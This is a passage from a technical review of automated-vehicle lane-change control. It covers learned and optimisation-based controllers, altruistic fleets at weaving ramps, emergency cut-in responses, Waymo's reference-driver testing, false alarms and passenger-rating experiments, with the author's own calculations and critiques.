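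| Controller | Speed, 25 vehicles (m/s) | Jerk, 25 vehicles (m/s³) | Speed, 50 vehicles (m/s) | Crash rate: 25 vehicles, 50 vehicles, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM with MOBIL | 27.48 | 0.87 | 25.63 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Greedy Gipps | 32.51 | 1.39 | 26.59 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Learned, with crash penalty | 28.84 | 1.31 | 25.88 | 3%, 7%, 21% |
| SECRM-2D | 32.45 | 0.86 | 26.32 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Ignoring comfort gained the greedy car almost no speed and raised its jerk by about 60%. Shi and colleagues conjecture that their controller would behave like the greedy car if its comfort weight were set to zero. The controller's speed advantage over MOBIL shrank from 5 m/s to 0.7 m/s in dense traffic. The 5 m/s figure is also a poor guide to ordinary motorways, because overtaking helps unusually much when all other vehicles are limited to half the car's speed.

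The learned rival's crashes are good evidence that a penalty alone is not enough. Thirty crash-free runs are weaker evidence that SECRM-2D is safe, since they are compatible with a true crash rate of nearly 10% per run. The distance formula is a better argument for its safety, but it holds only if the software knows how quickly other drivers react and how hard they brake. Those assumptions also affect speed, and in a harder overtaking test, raising the other drivers' reaction time from 0.1 s to 1 s lowered the car's average speed from 21.3 to 20.4 m/s.

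### Adding the driver behind to the reward

When a controller is trained on a single reward, a large gain in speed can mask a loss to the new follower. Yang, Li and colleagues therefore train two critics in *Convergent Harmonious Reinforcement Learning*. One estimates the car's own reward, which includes a penalty for switching target lanes too often. The other estimates a "harmony" cost that weights safety, comfort and efficiency equally and is meant to cover both the lane changer and the new follower. If the software predicts a collision with a probability above 0.8, it replaces the action with one from a game-theory model of the two drivers.

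On a simulated three-lane road with varying traffic density, the harmony controller made 40% more lane changes than an ordinary learned policy, so a courtesy term evidently doesn't have to reduce lane changing. The controller had no collisions, and the speeds of the vehicles around it differed 45% less from one another.

Yang and colleagues also used 1,417 lane changes from highD, a set of motorway recordings, choosing cases in which the time to collision fell below 6 seconds. They replaced the human lane changer with their controller. In one version the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded paths, and in another they followed IDM and MOBIL. The controller again had no collisions, and speeds around it varied 75% less than around human lane changers. In the version with IDM and MOBIL, the average speed of nearby vehicles rose by 2%, from 28.20 to 28.76 m/s.

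The 75% figure is less impressive than it looks. The measure covers vehicles up to 80 m ahead but only 20 m behind, so it would exclude the new follower in the truck scene, which is 60 m back. Where the surrounding vehicles replay recorded movements, they cannot react, so the controller can improve the figure only through its own speed or by changing which vehicles are within range. Yang and colleagues point out that congestion also lowers the measure, because vehicles then travel at similar speeds.

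The controller had no collisions in 1,417 cases, but its true collision rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 470, which would be very poor even for tight lane changes. It also cannot brake harder than 3 m/s². A simpler version with the collision check but without the second critic crashed once because it approached a slower vehicle too fast for its strongest braking to prevent a collision.

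### Planning around a driver nobody controls

Li, Chavez Armijos and Cassandras (2024), in *Robust Optimal Lane-changing Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, used optimisation to reduce the need to predict people. In their scene, an automated car wants to move into a faster lane where a human driver is following a second automated car. The two automated cars can communicate. The lane changer can merge ahead of the human driver, or it can go further forward and merge ahead of the other automated car. If the human driver simply keeps driving, the cost of merging ahead of that driver is

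cost = ∫ (αₜ + ½αᵤu²) dt + αᵥ(v_end − v_d)²

where u is acceleration, v_end is the final speed and v_d is the speed of the traffic in the faster lane. The α weights set the price of time, of hard acceleration and of arriving too slowly. To allow for a reaction, the software predicts the driver's best response to a planned path, revises the path and repeats the process, which always took fewer than five rounds in the simulations.

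Merging ahead of the other automated car requires no such prediction, because that car makes room and the human driver only has to keep following it. In the researchers' example, this was the better choice when the two automated cars started less than about 30 m apart, while merging ahead of the human driver was better at greater distances.

They compared both choices with lane changes by SUMO's simulated human drivers. Their disruption score combines the squared distance a driver has fallen behind with the squared shortfall in speed.

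| Lane change | Disruption to the human driver | Duration (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human lane changer | 678 | 7.4 |
| Automated, ahead of the human driver | 0.17 | 2.9 |
| Automated, ahead of the other automated car | 0 | 6.4 |

If the score came entirely from lost distance at one moment, a score of 678 would mean the driver was about 37 m behind schedule, and 0.17 would mean 0.6 m. The new followers in the Japanese recordings that Hou and colleagues analysed lost only 2.1 m on average. The simulated human lane changer therefore seems far more disruptive than a typical real one, and the gain over real drivers is probably much smaller than the table shows.

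Li and colleagues also set a minimum spacing of 0.6 s of travel plus 1.5 m. At 30 m/s this is 19.5 m, well below the one second of travel (30 m) that the UN rules require. Relying on a second automated car avoids the risk that a wrong guess about the human driver will spoil the plan, but the second car has to be in the right place. If 10% of cars are automated and they are randomly mixed into traffic, the car ahead of a given human driver is automated only one time in ten.

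### Including the traffic further back

These three controllers account for the vehicles close to the lane change. Kaviani, Sharath and colleagues, in *The Role of Social CAVs When Lane-Changing in Mixed-Traffic Conditions*, tried to account for all upstream traffic. Their automated cars use MOBIL to decide whether a discretionary change is worthwhile and social value orientation to predict whether a human driver will yield. They then use model predictive control to choose the time and place that most benefit the vehicles involved and least disturb the traffic behind. Automated cars further back adjust their gaps to damp any traffic wave.

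The main test simulated half an hour of traffic on 500 m of three-lane freeway, with 3,000 vehicles an hour, a tenth of which left at an off-ramp. That is about one vehicle every 3.6 seconds in each lane, so gaps were plentiful. The test compared the new design with an earlier cooperative one by Monteiro and Ioannou. With 75% of vehicles automated, the new design cut total risk by 82.9% and risky lane changes by 58.7%, while the older one cut them by 57.1% and 31.7%. Under the new design, traffic flow rose by only 1.4% and discomfort nearly tripled, though discomfort rose even more under the older design.

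Kaviani and colleagues also report that, with no automated vehicles, giving the simulated human drivers MOBIL for their discretionary lane changes cut total risk by 5%. It raised flow by 0.6% compared with the team's own copy of the older model and by 5.4% compared with the published results. Changing how the simulated people drive can therefore affect flow about as much as automating three-quarters of the vehicles, or more. The reduction in risk from automation is too large to be explained by such a change, but the 1.4% gain in flow is not convincing.

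### The fleet share at which altruism starts to help

A considerate car may achieve nothing if other drivers take advantage of the room it leaves. In *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, Wang, He and Li (2026) studied this at a weaving ramp, where an on-ramp is so close to the next off-ramp that joining and leaving traffic must cross paths. Drivers going straight on in the lane beside the ramps can stay there or make a discretionary change to the next lane. Too many move over because each ignores the delay this causes to others, whereas an altruistic car stays in the busy lane.

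Let x be the share of these drivers who stay. In the model, each lane becomes slower as more of them use it:

cost of staying = S + sx

cost of moving over = M + m(1 − x)

Selfish drivers keep switching until the two costs are equal, which happens at

x* = (m + M − S)/(s + m)

Suppose that x* is 60% and the best share for everyone together is 70%. Out of 100 cars, 60 stay and 40 move over. If 30 of the cars are automated and all of them stay, the busy lane becomes slower, so more human drivers leave it, until 30 of them stay and 40 move over. The total staying is still 60, and nobody's delay has changed. Delay remains unchanged until the fleet share reaches 60%, when every human driver has moved over and no more can leave to offset another altruistic car. Above 60%, total delay falls to its minimum at 70%.

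These are roughly the thresholds in one of the researchers' numerical examples. In another, with several types of driver and several degrees of altruism, delay began to fall only at about 75% and levelled off near 80%. These percentages are shares of through traffic in the lane beside the ramps, not of all vehicles on the road. As total delay fell, the automated cars' own delay rose considerably.

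The benefit also looks small. By a rough calculation from the calibrated costs, raising the share staying from 60% to 70% cuts the total cost of delay by only about 2%. Wang and colleagues calibrated the model on SUMO runs with 1,400 vehicles an hour and say it suits free-flowing traffic better than queues, where more delay could be saved.

The high threshold depends on human drivers adjusting fully to what the fleet does. That is plausible for commuters who use the same ramp every day, but less so for people passing through once. If 20 of the 100 drivers always stayed, out of habit, altruistic cars would begin to help at a share of 40%. Wang and colleagues also cite simulations in which a fleet of 5 to 10% was enough to raise speeds and suppress traffic waves. Human drivers probably can't cancel out smoother driving as easily as they can fill a lane left free.

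*Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps* (Paul, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the equations for whole streams of traffic with 1,000 simulated vehicles that gradually adjust their lane choices. As the fleet grew, delay again stayed flat at first, then fell, then levelled off. The two studies share researchers and a cost model, so their agreement is more a check on the mathematics than independent evidence. After a sudden change in the mix of traffic, fleets that made up 70% or more of vehicles settled within a few steps, while those at 40 to 50% took 30 to 40 steps.

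Paul and colleagues also measured how evenly the vehicles share the delay. A fully altruistic fleet had a Gini coefficient of about 0.014, against 0.009 for fleets with mixed degrees of altruism. Both values are tiny, but the fully altruistic fleet's higher value supports the earlier objection that the same considerate cars would be delayed at every ramp.

### Drivers who single out automated cars

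Human drivers in the weaving-ramp model benefit from altruistic cars without seeking them out, but Hunter, Guin and colleagues (2022) simulated drivers who deliberately target automated cars in *Development of Tools to Model Driver Behavior*, a study for the Georgia Department of Transportation. At a freeway exit, an aggressive driver passes the queue, picks the farthest automated car within reach and forces a way in directly in front of it. In the simulation, which also used SUMO, the aggressive drivers saved time at the expense of both the automated cars and ordinary human drivers. Hunter and colleagues concluded that such behaviour could reduce the road's capacity.

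In a queue moving at 10 m/s, with 22 m of road for each car, a car passes every 2.2 seconds. A driver who skips 50 cars saves 110 seconds, and those 50 cars lose 2.2 seconds each, also 110 seconds in total. Queue-jumping by itself therefore only transfers time from patient drivers to an impatient one. The road loses capacity, and total delay rises, if the automated car brakes hard and then leaves a long gap that nobody fills.

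This is a mandatory lane change, but the same weakness could appear in a discretionary one. If an automated car brakes for anyone who edges towards it, impatient drivers can rely on it to let them in. The car could yield less readily, by keeping a somewhat shorter gap in slow queues or declining to open one for a driver who has just passed the whole line. But once the other car is actually coming across, the automated car has to avoid the crash. The Georgia team programmed its aggressive drivers to target automated cars, so the simulation shows what such behaviour would do, but not how many people would try it.

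### Controllers tuned to the model

The main weakness of all this work is how simple the simulated drivers are. MOBIL predicts real lane changes little better than guessing, so a controller that does well among MOBIL drivers may have adapted to habits that real people don't have. Shi and colleagues tested their policy at speed limits not used in training, but the other drivers followed the same model as in training. Kaviani and colleagues drew on the same line of research for their simulated drivers' social value orientations and for the way their automated cars predict those drivers' behavior.

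The error can make a controller too cautious or too bold. In the truck scene, if the automated car pulls out and stays at 25 m/s, an IDM follower brakes about twelve times harder than it needs to avoid contact. If the reward penalises braking forced on others, training with such followers exaggerates the harm and may produce an overcautious car. If the reward penalises only collisions, the car can become too bold, because these followers always notice a car cutting in and respond at once. With a lag gap of 15 m, the IDM formula gives braking of about 44 m/s², several times more than real tyres can deliver, whereas a real driver who has not noticed the car would not brake at all.

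Replaying recorded traffic gives realistic paths, but the recorded drivers cannot react to the automated car by making room for it or braking to avoid it. This is a serious limitation for studying discretionary lane changes, where the result depends largely on what the new follower does.

A better test would train a controller with one kind of simulated driver and evaluate it with several others, including some who react late, close the gap on purpose or fail to notice the indicator. If its ranking against rival controllers changed with the driver model, the original ranking would be weak evidence of which controller is better. Bad results are more informative than good ones, because a policy that crashes among simulated drivers who never look away is clearly not ready for the road, while one that avoids crashes may do so only because those drivers are easy to share a road with.

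## Emergency tests: responding to a crash threat

Emergency tests deliberately expose an automated vehicle to the danger created by an inattentive human driver, which simulations with always-attentive drivers leave out. They are run in a simulator, on a closed track or by replaying a real crash. In most of them, another vehicle cuts in front of the automated car or brakes hard. A hazard can also appear while the automated car is halfway into another lane, when it has less room and a harder decision to make.

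### Why tenths of a second matter

Suppose a car moves in 10 m ahead of the automated car, travelling 8 m/s slower, and then holds its speed. The automated car has to lose 8 m/s before the gap closes. If it starts braking after r seconds, the gap has already shrunk by 8r metres, so the braking it needs is

b = 8² / [2(10 − 8r)]

| Delay before braking | Braking needed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 m/s² |
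| 0.5 s | 5.3 m/s² |
| 0.75 s | 8 m/s² |
| 1 s | 16 m/s² |

Tyres on a dry road can slow a car at roughly 8 m/s², so a car that takes longer than three-quarters of a second to respond cannot avoid this crash by braking.

Several steps have to fit into that delay. The sensors detect that the other car is moving sideways. The software predicts whether it will come right across or is only drifting within its lane, then chooses whether to brake, steer, do both or carry on. The brakes and steering also need time to respond. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios*, give the stopping distance as

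D = v(τ₁ + τ₂/2) + v²/(2b)

where τ₁ is the delay before the brakes bite and τ₂ is the time the braking takes to build up to its full strength b. If τ₁ is 0.1 s and τ₂ is 0.2 s, a car at 25 m/s needs 5 m more than the 39 m it would need with instant brakes. Their algorithm responds in stages as the distance shrinks, with a warning, then braking, then steering. If it cannot find a clear path, it brakes as hard as possible to soften the impact.

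### When steering beats braking

To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car needs v²/(2b) of road. To steer round it, the car moves sideways by one lane width w. If it accelerates sideways at a for the first half of that distance and slows at the same rate for the second half, the move takes

t = 2√(w/a)

For a 3.5 m lane and a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², that is about 1.7 s at any forward speed. The car covers vt metres in that time, so steering needs less road than braking when

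v > 4b√(w/a)

With braking at 8 m/s², the crossover speed is near 27 m/s (96 km/h), where braking and steering both need about 45 m. Braking takes less distance at lower speeds (14 m versus 25 m at 15 m/s), and steering takes less at higher speeds (59 m versus 77 m at 35 m/s). A delay in noticing the obstacle lengthens both distances but does not change the crossover speed.

The formula overestimates the time needed to steer around an obstacle the width of a car, because it assumes a complete lane change. The automated car only needs to move about 2 m sideways before reaching the obstacle, which takes 0.9 s, and it can straighten up while passing. With that shorter time, the crossover speed is about 14 m/s.

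If the obstacle is moving, the gap needed to avoid it depends on the closing speed. When a car cuts in travelling 8 m/s slower than the automated vehicle, braking at 8 m/s² uses up 4 m of the gap, while a full lane change uses up 13 m. Braking is therefore usually the better response to a cut-in, and steering is most useful for avoiding a stopped car or a fallen load on a fast road.

A car can also brake and steer at the same time, but the two must share the tyres' limited grip. If the total is 8 m/s², a car that steers at 5 m/s² can still brake at √(8² − 5²), or 6.2 m/s². Starting from 27 m/s, the combined manoeuvre takes about 36 m instead of 45 m.

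### An occupied lane, a wet road and a car close behind

A car travelling at 30 m/s that detects a stopped vehicle 52 m ahead can just complete a lane change in that distance. If it brakes fully instead, it will hit the vehicle at about 8 m/s (30 km/h). But if there is a car alongside, swerving would replace a fairly slow impact with a collision at full speed, and would involve a driver who had no part in the original problem. Braking also makes a crash less severe even when it can't prevent it. In this case, the car loses more than 90% of its kinetic energy before the impact.

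In theory, a wet road favours steering over braking. If it halves the available braking and sideways acceleration, the braking distance doubles but the time for a lane change rises by only about 40%, so the crossover speed drops to 19 m/s. But the car needs an accurate estimate of its grip. A car that overestimates its grip while braking will usually take longer to stop but stay in its lane. The same error while steering may make it slide into other traffic.

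A car close behind makes hard braking dangerous. Suppose both cars are doing 25 m/s, 15 m apart, and the driver behind takes a second to react. If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s² and the driver behind then does the same, they collide with a speed difference of about 8 m/s. If the automated car brakes at only 4 m/s², the driver behind has plenty of room, but the automated car takes 78 m to stop instead of 39 m. To stop at the same place, it has to start braking about 1.6 seconds earlier. The main benefit of predicting what other drivers will do is to gain this time.

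### When the automated car is already changing lanes

If a threat appears partway through an ordinary 5-second lane change, the car can turn back or finish quickly, using up to 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. That is firm but well below the limit on a dry road.

| Time since the car began to move over | Distance moved sideways | Time to return | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.3 m | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |
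| 1.7 s (wheels reach the line) | 0.8 m | 1.4 s | 1.6 s |
| 2.5 s (halfway) | 1.75 m | 2.1 s | 1.2 s |
| 3.5 s | 2.9 m | 2.3 s | 0.7 s |

Turning back is quicker than finishing the lane change until just after a typical car's wheels reach the line. At the halfway point, turning back takes nearly a second longer, because the car must first stop moving sideways toward the new lane.

The better choice also depends on where the threat is. In the truck scene, if the truck brakes suddenly, the automated car should normally keep going left. If a fast car appears from behind in the left lane, the automated car should turn back unless it has already crossed the line. After crossing, it may do better to finish the lane change and accelerate, since the driver behind has to brake less for a faster car. If the vehicle ahead in the left lane brakes, the automated car has to brake too, and any steering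 uses some of the tire grip it needs for braking. The gap it left in its original lane may also have closed, so it has to keep watching both lanes.

*Comparative Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Strategies at Highway Merges* (Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a TU Delft study, simulates human drivers who check MOBIL's safety condition throughout a lane change and steer back if it fails. An automated car could use a similar abort rule, but it would also have to allow for how far it had already moved into the next lane. In this simulation, as in most of the tests below, the automated car is keeping its lane when the threat appears, so the results provide little evidence of how well automated cars abort their own lane changes.

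### Measuring response time from surprise

It is hard to say how fast a driver should respond to a cut-in, because a car may drift for a while before it crosses the line, which makes the start of the cut-in unclear. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes timing the response from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. The driver responds once enough surprising evidence has accumulated.

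Waymo used this idea to build a reference driver, a model of an attentive human to compare its software with. It called the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". As Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, its response time follows a straight line fitted to real human responses:

response time = c + k × ramp-up time

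The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to develop. With illustrative values of 0.4 s for c and 0.6 for k, the model would give a response time of 0.7 s for a car that swerves across in half a second and 1.6 s for one that drifts over in two seconds. A fixed reaction time would be too slow for the first car or too fast for the second.

Raising c makes the reference driver slower to respond and the test easier to pass. Waymo uses a higher c for conflicts with vehicles than for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, who are more easily hurt, so lane-change conflicts with other cars are judged by the more lenient standard. Waymo also simulates the reference driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best result. This gives the model an advantage over any human driver, who has to choose without knowing the outcome.

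*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model in which a simulated driver does have to choose how to respond. The driver estimates distance and speed from how quickly another vehicle appears to grow, and cannot perceive very slow growth. The driver imagines many possible paths for that vehicle and compares them with the current plan. Signs that the plan is going wrong accumulate, and once their total passes a threshold, the driver looks for a new plan. The driver considers only a limited number of plans, as a person under pressure would, and needs 0.2 s to move a foot between the pedals.

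These limits produce believable mistakes. In one run in the preprint *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the simulated driver reacts too late to stop and steers too gently, although a sharper turn would have avoided the crash. The model's response times still vary less than people's. In one driving-simulator scenario, about 10% of the human participants crashed without noticeably reacting, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model does not represent distraction.

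Waymo (2026) calls this model ReD, for "reference driver", and uses it to assess its software. It has advantages over NIEON for judging responses to a cut-in, because it can slow down in anticipation and combine braking with swerving. But Schumann and colleagues tested it with a braking car ahead, an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane and a car that fails to yield at an intersection, not with a cut-in by a car going the same way. The model also assumes that the other vehicle does not react, whereas a driver cutting in may notice the automated car and turn back.

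### How Waymo's software compares with the reference driver

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues replayed fatal crashes from ten years in Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software in place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In 16 cases the software still got into a conflict that required urgent action. The team then put the NIEON model in the same position, at the same speed, so that they compared only the emergency responses.

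| | Waymo's software | NIEON reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The difference in crashes avoided is two cases, too few to show that the software avoids more crashes in general. The injury result is stronger because the software had the lower risk in all 16 cases. Waymo (2022) said the aim was to try out a method of comparison. SAE published its version of the study in April 2026, but the figures are the ones Waymo released in 2022, so they do not describe Waymo's current software.

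Kusano and colleagues describe a much larger set of tests, with more than 13,000 scenarios, which Waymo ran before it started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Conflicts with vehicles made up 52% of the scenarios. Waymo ran them all in simulation, many with sensor data recorded on a test track, and repeated about 70 on a track with dummies to check the simulator. The software passed the tests, which required it to match or beat NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries in each of 35 groups of scenarios, so strength in one kind of conflict could not make up for weakness in another.

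None of these scenarios took place on a freeway. The speed limit in the area was at most 30 mph (13 m/s), and Kusano and colleagues mention freeways only as a possible later addition. The 2026 work extends the reference driver and gives no freeway results. These studies therefore leave unclear how Waymo's software compares with an attentive human when a car cuts in at 30 m/s.

### Reacting before the other car crosses the line

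In the Delft simulation, Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues compared two ways for an automated car to handle a cut-in. A reactive car responds only when the middle of the other vehicle crosses the line. A predictive car responds as soon as the manoeuvre starts, and also slows in advance for vehicles about to join from a ramp. They simulated half an hour of traffic on a two-lane motorway with an on-ramp, ten times for each combination of ramp traffic and share of automated cars.

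More human drivers had to abandon their merges as the share of reactive cars grew. When ramp traffic was heavy and half of the main-road vehicles were reactive, 30 drivers did so, compared with fewer than one on average when the automated cars were predictive. The risk in merging ahead of a reactive car peaked about halfway through the manoeuvre, just before the automated car began to respond, whereas it stayed low throughout when the driver merged ahead of a predictive car.

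The difference did not depend on how the automated cars followed other vehicles. When the researchers gave every vehicle the IDM and MOBIL, conflicts in heavy ramp traffic averaged 411 with reactive cars and 6 with predictive ones. They counted a conflict when two vehicles passed the same point within half a second of each other.

The benefit of prediction is probably smaller on the open road than in these results. The predictive cars in the simulation always knew when a driver had decided to change lanes, so they never braked for someone who was staying in their lane. Merges from a ramp are also easier to predict than discretionary lane changes, because the ramp driver's lane is about to end.

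In *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulated a scene similar to the truck scene, but with the roles reversed. A driver comes up behind a slower vehicle and pulls out into the automated car's path. The automated car's software predicts the move from clues such as sideways speed, position in the lane and time to collision with nearby vehicles. It gave about 2.5 seconds of warning before the other car reached the lane line, compared with 3 to 4 seconds in other scenarios. Once the software expects a lane change, it treats the other car as already in the new lane.

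| | Reactive | Early braking | Early lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crash | No crash | No crash |
| Response before the time of the reactive car's crash | 0.97 s | about 3.5 s | about 3.5 s |
| Hardest braking before that time | 6.4 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |

The early lane change was by far the smoothest response, but the automated car could make it only because the researchers gave it a third lane with room in it. They ran each strategy only three times and reported one run, so the study shows that early warning can prevent a crash, but not how often it would.

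The early-braking car may also have overreacted. It was never less than 3.9 seconds from a collision, yet it braked at 4.4 m/s², hard enough to trouble a driver close behind. It set its speed with the IDM, which is known to brake too hard when a car cuts in.

The software's measure of risk can also miss a nearby car. The software adds up 1 divided by the time to collision for the vehicles in each lane and ranks the lane with the lower total as safer. A car close behind in the next lane at the same speed has no finite time to collision, so it adds nothing to the total. Detecting that car requires a separate check on whether the lane is free.

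### Escaping with a car close behind

Dong, Chen and Labi (2021), in *Addressing crash-imminent situations caused by human driven vehicle errors*, used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test a case where the automated car could not simply brake. In their four-vehicle scenario, one driver pulled out to overtake without noticing the automated car in the blind spot, while another vehicle followed the automated car too closely for it to brake hard. A person steered the overtaking car with a gaming wheel. If the automated car took no evasive action, it always crashed.

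The software uses a simple form of model predictive control. Every twentieth of a second, it tries several random sequences of steering, braking and accelerating, and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk. When the planner was well tuned, the car avoided at least 85% of the crashes at average speeds of 15, 20 and 25 m/s, with 20 runs for each setting. That is a good result for such a simple method, but with 17 successes out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

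The planner did best when it looked only 0.15 s ahead. Dong and colleagues explain this by the growing errors in longer predictions and by how soon the crash would happen. The random search probably contributed too, because the software tried at most 30 sequences of actions. With nine possible actions at each step, there are 729 sequences of three steps and about 3.5 billion of ten. A better search might make longer plans worthwhile. A car that plans only 0.15 s ahead can dodge the nearest vehicle but cannot check where a 1.7 s swerve will end.

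*SACA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested evasive manoeuvres with a real car. Its system gives a language model a written description of the scene, and the model chooses one of eight responses, including braking, changing lanes and a deliberate skid that turns the car sideways. The system starts preparing when a collision is 5.5 seconds away and acts when it is 1.3 seconds away. For safety, the threats were partly virtual. In one scene, a stationary inflatable car stood in for a truck crossing an intersection.

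The other scene is closer to a cut-in. The car was travelling at 12 m/s towards an obstacle in its lane, while a vehicle to its right was moving left and blocking the way around the obstacle. SACA braked. With the obstacle about 16 m away, the car had room to stop, which took 9 m, but not to complete a lane change, which took 20 m. Software trained to imitate expert drivers changed lanes and had a minor collision every time. SACA's average loss over ten runs, a measure that combines the force of an impact with the likelihood of injury, was 0.07, compared with 0.49 for the imitation-trained software.

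The results leave out runs in which the language model answered too late. It had 4.2 seconds to answer but took 5.3 seconds on average in this scene and 5.7 seconds at the intersection. SACA can fall back on ordinary emergency braking or steering when no answer is ready, and on a busy day it would presumably have done so in most cases. The tests show that the language model often chose well when it answered in time. A faster model could remove the delay, but researchers would still need to include every run in the results.

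### False alarms and needless braking

The earlier an automated car responds to a possible threat, the less certain it is that the threat is real. Suppose one in every 10,000 vehicles that the car passes is about to cut in dangerously. A predictor that catches 95% of these vehicles and wrongly flags only 1% of the others will raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one.

What the car does with such a warning therefore matters more than how early it comes. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. If a response would prevent the crash, it is worth making when

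p > cost of the response / cost of the crash

Suppose a crash does 1,000 units of harm, easing off the accelerator does 1 and braking hard does 50, mostly because of the danger to whoever is behind. Easing off then makes sense once the probability of a crash reaches 0.1%, but hard braking only at 5%. With the predictor above, an alarm means a probability of about 1%, so the car should ease off and keep monitoring the other car. If the other car keeps coming, the probability rises and firmer braking becomes worthwhile. Swerving should have an even higher threshold, because it takes the car into someone else's path.

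Schumann and colleagues had the same problem when they built their simulated driver. If the driver treated every physically possible path as a real prospect, it would keep taking needless evasive action because any vehicle in the next lane might swerve. They solved this by having the driver assume that others will follow the rules, such as keeping to their lane, until there is evidence otherwise.

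Some automated driving software seems to overreact. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 108 cut-in tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware had no collisions, so it would have passed a test that counted only collisions, but the assessment rated 98 of the runs (91%) as ultra-conservative. In most runs, Autoware began braking as soon as the test case started. The strongest overbraking came in 17 low-risk runs where slowing at less than 1 m/s² would have been enough. Afterwards, the car typically took about 15 seconds to regain speed.

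SACA's tests are unusual in measuring false alarms directly. Each method also faced situations that needed no response, and each unnecessary manoeuvre added 0.5 points to its false-alarm score, or 1 point if the vehicle skidded. At the intersection, SACA averaged 0.05, equivalent to one unnecessary manoeuvre without a skid in ten runs. Without information about risks and other road users' intentions, its collision loss rose only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61, but its false-alarm score rose to 0.39. This information mainly helped SACA avoid reacting to harmless situations.

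Needless braking on a real road would endanger the driver behind, and in dense traffic it could start a traffic wave. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo can simulate the danger to the driver behind. When the simulated Waymo car slows and a recorded vehicle behind would hit it, a model of human behaviour controls that vehicle instead, making it brake or swerve after a realistic delay. Designers could use the same method to compare early, gentle braking with late, hard braking, then check the results against rear-end crash rates in real traffic.

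### What chosen scenarios leave out

Waymo's large set of tests leaves out some collisions that can follow an evasive manoeuvre. The collision count excludes impacts that involve only the rear of the automated car, although the serious-injury count includes them. Both counts exclude later collisions with vehicles that were not part of the original conflict, even if the automated car stopped in front of them or swerved into their lane. Kusano and colleagues left these collisions out because they would have had to predict how other drivers would respond, but this excludes much of the harm that overreaction might cause. The reconstructed fatal crashes also leave out cases in which another vehicle struck the automated car from behind.

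The choice of scenario difficulty has a similar effect. Waymo concentrates on scenarios in which an attentive driver might or might not avoid a crash, because very easy and impossible ones do not help distinguish good responses from bad. This is sensible for testing collision avoidance, but needless braking shows up mainly in easy scenarios, as it did with Autoware, so a test of overcaution needs many of them.

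A set of scenarios also cannot give a crash rate. Waymo does not weight its scenarios by how often they happen, and a driving system that handles 99% of them could still be dangerous if the other 1% were common. When Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on its road testing with safety drivers, 106 of them (25%) involved situations that its scenarios did not cover. Many of these involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unexpected ways. Waymo added scenarios to cover them, but motorway driving would involve other unexpected situations.

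People may also leave smaller gaps when they cut in ahead of automated cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) compared 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars with 3,172 ahead of human drivers in the same recordings. The median gap was 7.6 m ahead of the Waymo cars and 9.6 m ahead of the human drivers, and the difference remained when the researchers matched the cut-ins by speed. Test scenarios based on how people cut in ahead of one another may therefore be too easy.

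## Experiments with people: how passengers and other drivers react

A lane change can satisfy every distance rule and still alarm a passenger or annoy the driver behind. Researchers study these reactions by showing people videos of automated driving, putting them in simulators or having them drive near a test car. Most experiments cover either the passenger or the surrounding drivers.

### What passengers object to

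*Automated lane changing using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van den Haak, 2021), a master's thesis at TU Delft, compared MOBIL with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The 1,085 participants, from 69 countries, watched one-minute videos filmed from the driver's seat of an automated car on a simulated three-lane motorway. They pressed a key whenever they thought the car should not have changed lanes, or should have changed and didn't. They could press as often as they liked, and rated the driving from 1 to 5 after each video. Each person saw 32 of the 120 videos, half with each controller.

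| | Learned model | MOBIL |
|---|---|---|
| Average key presses per video | 3.72 | 5.09 |
| Standard deviation between people | 7.61 | 9.04 |
| Efficiency rating | 4.12 | 3.87 |
| Safety rating | 4.05 | 3.84 |
| Human-likeness rating | 4.12 | 3.93 |
| Reliability rating | 4.09 | 3.87 |
| Lane changes per video | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The learned model did better on every rating, though only by about a fifth to a quarter of a point. It also changed lanes less often, which may be the main reason people preferred it, since the number of presses per lane change was similar, at about 2.2 for the learned model and 2.3 for MOBIL. These ratios are rough because some presses were for changes that the car failed to make. The preferred model was also faster in separate runs in the heaviest traffic, averaging 89% of its desired speed with about five lane changes in 200 seconds, compared with 80% and nearly 13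 lane changes for MOBIL.

Key presses rose most sharply around lane changes. MOBIL often changed lanes and returned a few seconds later. Its bias toward the right lane also made it move right too early, so it got stuck behind a slower vehicle or passed one on the wrong side. People objected when it cut in close to another car and when it hesitated before overtaking.

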